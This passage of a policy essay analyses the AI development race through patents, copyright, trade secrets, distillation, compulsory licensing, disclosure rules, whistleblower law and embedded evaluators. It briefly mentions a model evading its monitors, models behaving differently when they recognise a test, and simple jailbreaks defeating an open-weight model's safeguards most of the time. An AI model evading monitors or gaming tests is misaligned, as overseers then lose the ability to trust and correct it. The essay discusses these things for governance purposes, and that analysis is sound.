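In theory, a patent is the strongest of these rights, because it blocks even a rival that made the same invention independently. The first company to file gets the patent and one that files a week later gets nothing, so patents directly reward speed.

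In practice, patents have little effect on frontier AI. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, note that Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a free online paper in 2017. They add that much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and that patent examination is slow compared with progress in the field. They liken AI patents to lottery tickets, which may be worth buying even if most turn out to be worth very little.

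Recent American decisions differ on how readily AI methods can be patented. In April 2025 the federal appeals court that handles patents held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that merely applying established machine learning to a new kind of data isn't patentable. Five months later the Patent Office reversed a finding that a Google DeepMind training method was too abstract to patent, and warned against excluding AI inventions from patent protection. American law also requires a human inventor, so more inventions may become unpatentable as AI does more of the research.

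Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because developers train models inside their own data centres, where a patent holder can't see which methods they use. A developer with a valuable method will therefore often do better to keep it secret.

The duty to publish an invention should spread knowledge, but patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. Gan's racing developers take just as long to get through the whole takeoff period, so a method filed at the start would become public only when the race was over.

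#### Copyright

For AI developers, copyright mostly affects the cost of training data. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether training was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the plaintiffs had offered weak evidence that Meta's models would harm their sales. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

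European courts disagreed too. In November 2025, London's High Court held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics its models had memorized. All four decisions came from trial courts, so higher courts could overturn them.

Developers pay for data whether they win or lose the race, so copyright hardly changes the reward for winning. It mainly affects who can enter. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals about eight days of its revenue at the rate reported for July 2026, but would bankrupt most start-ups. Azoulay and colleagues expect that if developers need licences, only the richest will be able to assemble enough data. This might reduce the number of developers in the race, but it would select them for wealth rather than carefulness.

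Copyright also gives developers little protection from one another. American law requires a human author, so a developer usually has no copyright in its model's answers. A developer that defends training on other people's books as fair use would also find it hard to object when a rival trains on its chatbot's answers.

#### Trade secrets

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute the growing number of trade secret lawsuits to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other protection for AI technology.

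The main case between frontier developers ended badly for xAI, which brought it. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining source code and other secrets through employees who had left xAI for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version of the complaint in February 2026. xAI then focused on a presentation that one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in some training techniques and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4.

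Judge Lin dismissed the case for good in June, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She saw no evidence that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, and said that asking candidates about their past work was routine. OpenAI says Li never worked there. xAI is suing him separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

The ruling leaves a lot of room for knowledge to spread. Azoulay and colleagues describe training a model as partly a craft that textbooks seldom cover, in which developers learn by trial and error which settings work and how to deal with irregular data. An engineer can legally bring that judgment to a new employer, though taking a file may be illegal.

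Lawsuits can still discourage people from changing employers. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over the alleged theft of hardware secrets, and OpenAI countersued in November. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it and that Apple is trying to intimidate others who might leave, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). OpenAI also accuses Apple of getting OpenAI's device plans from an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI. Each company denies the other's claims. The dispute concerns consumer devices, but AI model developers could use the same tactics.

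#### Limits on changing employer

A non-compete clause keeps know-how inside a company by barring staff from joining a rival for a time. California, where most of the American frontier developers do much of their research, does not enforce these clauses. The FTC tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas judge struck the ban down and the agency stopped defending it in September 2025. The rules therefore vary by state. British courts enforce reasonable clauses, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep some of its London researchers from joining rivals for up to a year.

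In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55%. Enforcing non-competes everywhere would lengthen leads, but it would also make them more valuable. It would also make it harder for researchers who think their employer is reckless to leave for a competitor or start one. Had California enforced such clauses, the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic might have had to wait to do so. It's hard to say whether that delay would have been good or bad for safety, because Anthropic was a more cautious competitor but also added another developer to the race.

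A government that wants to keep the safety benefit could void non-competes only for safety staff. These staff could then leave a developer they distrusted and take what they had learned about preventing harm to another.

#### Terms of use and distillation

Frontier developers' terms of use generally forbid customers from training competing models on the answers they get. These terms are the main legal barrier to distillation, but they bind only people who accept them.

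The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid their identities by using shared subscriptions and a grey market of resellers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its use on this scale, in breach of the providers' terms, to develop frontier models faster and more cheaply.

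Suing for breach of contract would be slow, and collecting damages in China would be even harder. A developer can also avoid the contract by buying other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks.

American developers have therefore turned to technical defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. The government has mostly given advice. By mid-October it had neither added the accused companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist, nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

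US security agencies advise AI developers to subtly alter their models' answers, without telling the user, when they are highly confident that a request is part of a malicious distillation campaign, according to Hsiao (2026), *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*. This could give worse answers to more honest customers than distillers. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts are distilling its model. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers. Outside safety testers are especially at risk of being flagged because they also send thousands of systematic questions. Developers should at least exempt registered testers.

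Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that stopping distillation is desirable because it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. She wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to put the Chinese companies involved on the Entity List.

Her argument works if American developers would spend the extra time on safety. But they are racing one another too, and a longer lead over Chinese followers doesn't put any of them further ahead of its American rivals. Without a common rule on speed, they would probably spend much of the extra time on that domestic race. Blocking distillation would also make the lead more valuable to whoever won it.

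### Whether these rights decide who can compete

Azoulay and his co-authors doubt that formal rights and secrecy will keep innovative newcomers out for long. They borrow a framework from the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that profiting from an invention takes two things: control of the knowledge, and control of the other assets needed to sell it. For AI they list six of these assets:

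- computing power
- the systems that deliver a model to its users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users, which improves the model and attracts more users.

They think that knowledge will leak but that the largest technology companies will keep control of these assets, leaving a few dominant developers. The insulin market followed this pattern. Brands and distribution have kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant decades after key patents expired.

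Their best evidence from AI comes from a leak. In early 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Free access to a good model produced many new developers, but the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, kept winning customers.

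The paper's market facts date from about 2024, and events since then have only partly supported its argument. Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated, but OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed at the frontier using rented chips. A newcomer evidently doesn't need to own the scarce assets, as long as it can make a deal with a company that owns them.

If Azoulay and colleagues are broadly right, changing these rules would reduce the risk less than Gan's 49% suggests. Nobody has measured how much of the advantage of a head start comes from legal rights and secrecy, but suppose it is a fifth, and the rest comes from chips, customers and data. Abolishing every right and secret would then reduce the risk only to about 66%, and no government would go that far.

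Azoulay and colleagues would prefer to open up the other assets, for example by having research agencies negotiate for computing power and distribute it to universities and start-ups. This would help competition, but it could also bring more developers to the frontier, which increases the danger in most race models.

### Making a leader share: the Bell System decree

Governments can also order a company to license its inventions. The best-studied example is the 1956 settlement with AT&T and its telephone group, the Bell System. The government had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment maker. The Defense Department lobbied for Bell, which had helped develop radar and ran a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Justice Department settled without separating the two companies. Bell had to stay out of other industries and license its existing patents without charge to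 almost anyone who asked. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

The settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited the freed patents, since an inventor who built on a free Bell patent still had to cite it. To estimate how many citations there would have been without the settlement, they matched 4,533 of Bell's older patents with 70,180 patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations.

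Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. The Bell patents drew more citations from 1955, after Bell had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the Bell group expired. Over the first five years, citations to the Bell patents were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been, slightly more than the 15% in Corrigan's brief. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, established companies. Firms that gained nothing from the decree didn't cite Bell's patents more, which makes it less likely that the increase came from Bell working in fields that were about to boom.

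But there was no increase in the telephone equipment industry, which the lawsuit was supposed to open up. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's inventions freely and still have nobody to sell to.

An AI decree could fail in the same way if it let others use a leading company's methods while a few companies kept control of the chips and the routes to customers. Start-ups would build more products with AI, but few would reach the frontier. That would disappoint an antitrust official. An official worried about the race might be relieved that few companies had joined it, but the reward for leading would be almost as large as before.

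The decree would also be harder to write. Bell's patents were already public, so competitors needed only permission to use them. An AI developer's most valuable methods are secret and not fully written down, so the decree would have to require the developer to explain them.

Bell's own research on its freed technologies fell, but by less than other companies' research rose. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell didn't cut back more because it was a regulated monopoly with a regulated rate of return. AI developers don't have a regulated return, so they might cut back more. Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about compulsory licensing because it could discourage the leaders from innovating. If the goal is to slow a race, however, the policy is meant to discourage capability research.

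The decree gave away existing patents and let Bell charge for later ones. If an AI decree did the same, developers would race for the next discovery as eagerly as before. To reduce the prize, a government would have to announce in advance that developers must share future capability methods. In Gan's model, domestic developers who shared every finding immediately would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would raise the hazard for all. He warns that delays, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the effect.

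### Licensing only safety methods

A narrower rule would let developers keep their capability methods but require them to license their safety methods for free. Other developers would then become safer without becoming more capable. This rule would be difficult to apply because many methods improve both safety and capability.

| Method | Effect on ordinary performance | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
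| Filters that catch requests for help with biological weapons | None, or slightly worse | Free licence |
| Tests for whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test | None | Free licence |
| Monitoring that keeps an agent within its assigned task | More reliable, so easier to sell | Licence for a fee |
| Training on people's ratings of a model's answers | Much more useful | No duty to license |

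A regulator could test a disputed method by measuring a model's performance on ordinary work with and without it. If the method doesn't improve performance, it belongs in the free group. Developers would try to present their safety methods as capability methods to avoid sharing them. When a regulator counts safety spending, they are tempted to present capability work as safety work instead. If the regulator used one definition for both purposes, developers couldn't count a method as safety spending without also having to share it.

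#### Would developers still invest?

Suppose a new method reduces the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points at any company that uses it. As in the first example, a disaster costs A and B $40 billion each and everyone else $400 billion. If A uses the method, its own expected loss falls by $80 million. If only A has the method, A also wins $100 million of business from B, so the method is worth $180 million to A.

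If A has to share the method, A loses the extra business but gains another $80 million, because a disaster at B would hurt A too. It is still worth $160 million to A, and everyone else gains a further $800 million from B's use of it. The duty to share stops A from investing only if the method costs between $160 million and $180 million to develop. A fee of $50 million from B would solve that problem, and B would gladly pay it.

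A method that prevents disasters but attracts no customers is even easier to share. Such a method is worth $80 million to A if only A uses it and $160 million if B uses it too, so A has good reason to give it away even if no law requires it. Volvo did something similar when it let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, invented in 1959.

The more serious danger is that each company waits for the other to pay for developing the method. If B develops it and has to share it, A gets the $160 million benefit for free. Under exclusive rights, A would lose $100 million of business if B invented the method first, so both would hurry to invent it. Exclusive rights speed up the invention of whatever they cover, which is desirable for safety methods.

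The American carmakers accused of avoiding competition on pollution controls had also agreed to share their patents on those controls for free. Carmakers have less reason to develop cleaner cars quickly if they gain nothing by being first.

#### What free licensing could add

In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 44%. It would fall to 32% if developers didn't respond by racing faster. Three developers might nearly double their productivity in safety research if they worked on different problems and shared everything. The gain would be much smaller if their work overlapped or if they already published most of it.

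Sharing safety procedures could also draw new developers into the race. Azoulay and colleagues count these procedures among the assets that protect established developers, especially if the law sets strict safety requirements. A newcomer with free access to them could meet the requirements sooner. It would be safer than a newcomer without them, but it would still be one more developer that could cause a disaster.

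A government should therefore pay for safety methods instead of taking them. It could publish a price it would pay for any method that independent testers find effective, if the inventor licenses it free to every developer. The $800 million benefit to outsiders in the example would justify a generous price. Inventors would still compete to be first, and nobody would gain by waiting for a rival to do the work. Some methods, such as weapons filters, would have to go to other developers in confidence, because a published description could help people evade them.

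## Deciding what may stay secret, and from whom

A weapons filter that developers share with one another but not with the public is neither open nor secret. Arguments about openness in AI often have no room for such a case, because they treat openness as a single choice. A government has to decide separately about four kinds of information:

- How capable a developer's models are, including those it hasn't released. Capability disclosure means revealing this without revealing how the developer made them.
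- How the developer made them. Algorithmic secrets are undisclosed methods that make models more capable, or cheaper to train or run.
- What the developer has learned about safety, including its accidents and its ways of preventing them.
- The model itself, meaning its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and strip out its safeguards without knowing how to train one.

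Each kind of information could be disclosed to a regulator, domestic rivals, foreign developers or the public. Publishing it discloses it to all four, including foreign developers, and can't be undone. A report to a regulator can stay confidential, though each extra copy gives spies another opportunity to steal the information.

### Knowing where rivals stand

In the Armstrong race, developers could take more risks once they knew how close their rivals were. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build on that model, in which the better performer always wins, but add luck, so that a lead only improves the odds. How much it improves them depends on how decisive the race is. Suppose one of two states is ahead by a tenth of what either could gain by dropping every precaution. That state wins 65% of the time with a decisiveness of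 6, and 88% with a decisiveness of 20.

When states learn one another's capabilities, those far apart in capability race less aggressively, but those that discover they are evenly matched cut safety sharply. In the paper's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, it is safer for both states to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless the race's decisiveness is above about 6.

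Races probably become more decisive as the route to the goal becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and speed took priority over caution. If AI follows this pattern, telling developers exactly where they stand in the race is safer now than it will be when the last steps to automated AI research are clear.

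Secrecy can also be dangerous because a state may race against a rival that is barely moving. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages," hoping the United States would give up. The Americans couldn't check, and their air force thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. So they built their own as fast as possible. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans. Proof of how few missiles the Soviet Union had might also have calmed them. An AI developer that hints at a breakthrough it hasn't made could likewise cause its rivals to skip tests as they try to catch up.

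When everyone can see that the leaders are far ahead, laggards often stop competing. Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but haven't, and the paper attributes such restraint partly to the obvious lead of the nuclear powers. North Korea, which was more hostile to its rivals, built them anyway. SpaceX rents much of its computing power to stronger AI developers, perhaps because it is too far behind them to compete, though the rental income alone could explain that choice.

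Public knowledge had the opposite effect in the space race, where the rivals were close. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and given its own a low priority, but it had a satellite in orbit four months after Sputnik. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast came in the same month, so it's hard to say how much each drove American policy.

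### Knowing whether rivals have slowed down

Unlike the states in that model, AI developers can respond to one another, and some say they would slow down if the others did. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

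Fudenberg and Koh calculate how quickly a company must learn that its rival has stopped racing for endless racing to be ruled out. If the rates in their main example are read as annual, each year of racing raises a company's own profit by 50%, lowers its rival's by 25%, and carries a 63% chance of disaster. A company that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has, but its rival races on until it learns of the stop. If that takes less than 15 years on average, the companies can't keep racing forever, because each would gain by stopping first. If the yearly chance of disaster is 45% instead, the limit is seven years.

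Both limits are generous because the danger is so extreme. Racing on is worth so little that stopping makes sense even with only a 6% chance that the rival finds out before disaster strikes. The limits also assume that each company knows its rival is willing to stop.

Without that trust, faster news can do harm. Suppose each company sees only an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, they may agree on a date and stop together, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather race until it has proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, a company can risk stopping first, because a willing rival would soon follow. In this example, faster news does harm only when the companies put the chance between roughly 7% and 12%, so this harm is a weak argument for secrecy.

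*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that a company can cheat on an agreement to go no faster than safety research by racing during the hidden period before it releases a new model. If safety research advances half as fast as capability can, a company that cheats for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. It keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing too, because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

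Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest hidden period at which both companies would still keep pace. The table applies it to invented figures. Racing again raises a company's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%, companies discount future profit at 30%, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| Yearly hazard rate when capability is ahead of safety | Longest hidden period |
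|---|---|
| 12.5% or less | None, since keeping pace fails even without secrecy |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any length |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. At a hazard rate of 13%, companies that hide their AI models for six months can't keep to the pace of safety research, but they could if each had to reveal its internal progress every month. They might still race, because in this model both companies racing remains an equilibrium however short the hidden period is.

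The paper suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten the period. These are outsiders who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models, as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has begun to do. But this works only if the information reaches the rival, so an evaluator who reports only to a regulator would not help.

The two groups of models therefore support different disclosures to rivals. Developers need to know that the others are keeping to an agreed pace, and an evaluator can confirm this without publishing a ranking or describing any developer's model. A brief confirmation wouldn't reveal that two developers were nearly tied, which is the knowledge that makes one-time races dangerous. It would also keep release dates and product plans out of the exchange, as competition law requires.

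### Publishing every method

A more radical step would be for domestic developers to publish all their capability findings immediately. In Gan's model, this slows them to the pace a common rule would set, partly because nobody can get ahead.

The other reason concerns the hazard. When three developers work separately, one that hurries gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but takes into account only a third of the hazard it adds. If they share everything, its research moves all three forward, but only a third as far as the same effort would have moved it alone. It then gets a third of the benefit and takes into account a third of the hazard, so the two are in proportion, as they would be under a common rule.

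In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. With a three-month delay, a developer could get up to three months ahead of two evenly matched rivals, which in Gan's model would raise its chance of winning from 33% to about 38%. Developers might also keep their best research private, and a regulator could detect this only by knowing their methods as well as they do. Foreign developers would also read everything that was published. A foreign company that published nothing could combine its own secrets with everyone else's findings, a possibility that Gan's model leaves out.

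His model also assumes that three developers who share their work advance no faster than one working alone. In practice, sharing would save them from repeating one another's experiments. That would hardly matter if they slowed to the common pace, because they could keep to it with less research. But if late or partial publication left them racing, the shared findings would speed up the race.

### Bostrom's warning about openness

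Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), comes close to the opposite conclusion about methods. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in chips and data, so the race is closer at the end. A leader that needed six months to make a finished system safe might have to give up its lead to a less careful developer. It also couldn't use a safety measure that made its AI run a hundred times slower without falling behind. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards.

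Bostrom adds that openness could leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so a general move towards openness would speed up capability research more than safety research. He is less sure that a legal duty to be open would speed up AI overall, because companies that can't profit from their discoveries may invest less in making them.

Bostrom and Gan reach different conclusions because Bostrom assumes a leader with time to spare, while Gan assumes that developers start level. The lead on benchmarks changes weekly, so today's frontier looks more like Gan's version. But published benchmarks don't cover unreleased models, and a large lead could open quickly if one company automated its research before the others.

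Gan's result also holds only if developers keep publishing until the end of the race, when holding back one finding would benefit them most. A developer that had shared everything for years could stop just as a single secret became decisive. Its rivals, including any reckless ones, would be right behind it, which is the situation Bostrom feared. A government that can't prevent this last-minute switch to secrecy should not force developers to publish their methods.

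Later work favours disclosing capability more than Bostrom did. He thought openness about capability might also tighten the race. That is still possible when rivals are close and a small lead decides the outcome, but Fudenberg and Koh show that hiding capability can also prevent companies from slowing down together. Bostrom's view of safety findings has held up better. He expected sharing them to be good for present and future generations, and thought outsiders should be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

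Bostrom also argues that openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolize advanced AI, but that computing power matters more when everyone has the same algorithms. Five companies hold most of the computing power, so publishing methods would spread the knowledge much more widely than the ability to use it. Developers that built on the same published code might also share a safety flaw, which would make their AI systems a poor check on one another.

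His warning about reckless developers applies even more strongly to weights than to research papers, because a developer that reads a paper still has to pay to train a model, while one that downloads the weights does not. Open weights let independent researchers examine a model closely, which is a good reason to allow them for models without dangerous abilities. But once a model can help someone build a weapon, open weights also let anyone remove the safeguards against that use.

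### What the law requires

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model before releasing it, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments have since brought it close to California's law. Its duties begin in January 2027.

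The EU's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as California | Summary of the training data and, where needed, of safety documents |
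| What only officials see | Risks from models in internal use, and safety incidents | Much the same as California | Technical documents, full safety reports and serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Trade secrets | Developers may redact published documents | Developers may redact published documents | Officials must keep them confidential |
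| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws makes a developer publish its algorithmic secrets or its weights. The EU comes closest to making developers disclose their methods. Its officials can ask how a developer designed and trained a model and can demand access to the model, including its source code, but they must keep what they learn confidential.

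California relies more on redaction. The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers may remove details from public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But nobody outside the company has to read the full version before the model goes on sale. If a developer redacts a failed test as a trade secret, officials may not learn of the failure until after an accident.

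A simple remedy would be to give the regulator an unredacted copy on the day the public version appears. California already trusts officials with other sensitive material. Its legislature had the Office of Emergency Services set up a confidential channel for summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that large developers use internally. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security (Goodwin, 2025).

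These confidential channels help officials, but rivals can't use them to find out whether a developer is secretly racing. The voluntary measures of 2026 have the same gap. Neither the 30-day federal review nor the audits under the White House Accord let one developer see how fast another is moving. If developers agreed on a pace, the regulator could fill this gap by announcing every month whether each of them had kept to it.

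California's maximum fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter a frontier developer that would rather hide something. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes at the rate reported for July 2026. A fine of 3% of revenue would cost it nearly $2 billion.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials when a redaction hides a danger, if the law protects them. The California Legislature's summary *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the protections in SB 53 as "enhanced." The law bars retaliation against staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

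The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a capability team may be the first to see a model evading its monitors, yet not be covered. Extending the protection to all staff and contractors would close this gap.

Since 2016, federal trade secret law has protected people who give a secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't help much with racing, because cutting a test from three months to three days is usually legal. SB 53 is better suited to AI because it also protects people who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, while EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

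#### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator can see what a redacted report leaves out and doesn't have to wait for an employee to come forward. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code calls for independent testing of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

As long as access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it from an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on all frontier developers and giving them a legal right of entry. It would also have to stop evaluators from passing algorithmic secrets between developers. Someone who spends a month inside OpenAI and the next inside Anthropic will remember some of what they saw, even if they take no files. Each developer should therefore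 have its own team of evaluators, who can't work for a competitor for a year or so after leaving.

### What to disclose, and to whom

These recommendations assume that developers are still racing and that no international agreement limits their speed. Foreign developers can read anything public, so the rows for them cover only what a government or company would give them beyond that.

| Information | Audience | Recommendation | Reason | Main risk |
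|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Regulator | Disclose in confidence, including unreleased models | Officials can act before release | Leaks or political misuse |
| Capability | Domestic rivals | Disclose in confidence, but only whether each developer is keeping to an agreed pace | Developers can slow down without fearing secret cheating | A poor inspection gives false assurance |
| Capability | Public | Disclose for released models | Outsiders can check developers' claims | Close rivals cut safety to get ahead |
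| Capability | Foreign developers | Protect, unless they offer verified information in return | One-sided disclosure wouldn't show whether they had slowed down | They overestimate the lead and race harder |
| Methods | Regulator | Disclose in confidence, on the developer's premises | Officials can check how fast research is moving | A spy steals several developers' secrets |
| Methods | Domestic rivals | Protect | Late or partial sharing could speed up the race | The prize for leading stays large |
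| Methods | Public | Protect | Nobody can reverse publication | Fewer outsiders can spot mistakes |
| Methods | Foreign developers | Protect | A longer lead could leave time for safety work | Domestic developers spend that time racing one another |
| Safety findings | Regulator | Disclose in confidence, without redactions | A redaction can hide a hazard | Developers look for fewer problems so that they have less to report |
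| Safety findings | Domestic rivals | Disclose, with sensitive details in confidence | A disaster at any developer hurts them all | Developers use safer methods as a reason to go faster |
| Safety findings | Public | Disclose, except details that help people evade safeguards | Independent researchers can test and improve the methods | Developers overuse the exception |
| Safety findings | Foreign developers | Disclose on the same terms as to the public | A disaster abroad could cause harm at home | Some findings also make models more capable |
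| Weights | Regulator | Disclose in confidence, through supervised access and without copies | Officials can test the real model | The developer provides a weaker version |
| Weights | Domestic rivals | Protect | A rival could skip both the cost of training and the safeguards | Rivals can't check the developer's safety claims |
| Weights | Public | Protect if the model has dangerous abilities, otherwise let the developer disclose | Nobody can recall a released model | Tests miss a danger, or a few closed developers gain too much power |
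| Weights | Foreign developers | Protect if the model has dangerous abilities | They could remove the safeguards | Distillation copies some of the abilities anyway |

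## Foreign developers and the combination of levers

A merger rule, research cap or disclosure law binds only developers within a government's reach. Developers elsewhere can continue at full speed, so how well a national policy works depends partly on how far behind they are.

### How far behind they are

The best measurements cover open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January.

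The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry reports that the best open-weight model in this field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails closed models by six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier models, so the gap may be closing.

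These figures compare only released models, and American and Chinese developers may both have better unreleased ones. Public benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. An undated forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Three months is therefore probably near the short end of the true range.

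### What a short lead can buy

If all American developers agree to work at half speed while a foreign developer three months behind them keeps its normal pace, the foreign developer catches up after six months. If the Americans work at three-quarters speed, catching up takes a year. In both cases the Americans lose their lead when they are three months behind their original schedule, so a three-month lead allows three months of delay in total, however they spread it out.

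That isn't much. In Gan's model, the common rule that cut the risk of catastrophe to 6% lengthened the takeoff period by 51 months. By interpolation between his results, a three-month delay would lower the risk from 75% to a little under 70%, and a six-month delay to a little over 60%. These estimates understate the risk, because they leave out any disaster that starts at the foreign developer.

The lead lasts longer if followers depend on the leaders. Suppose a third of the foreign developer's progress comes from copying American work, through published papers, distillation or theft. Halving the American pace would slow the foreign developer by a sixth, so it would catch up in nine months instead of six. Nobody knows the real share. But if China advances mainly by copying, as some people argue, an American slowdown would slow China too.

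A few months can be valuable when there is a specific job to do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a comparable open-weight model, arrived about five months later. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

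Five months was enough to find many flaws, though not necessarily to fix them. It would be far too short for research that takes years, such as working out how to control AI more capable than its developers. National rules can also miss domestic open-weight models. The White House's voluntary review doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

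### When an early lead lasts

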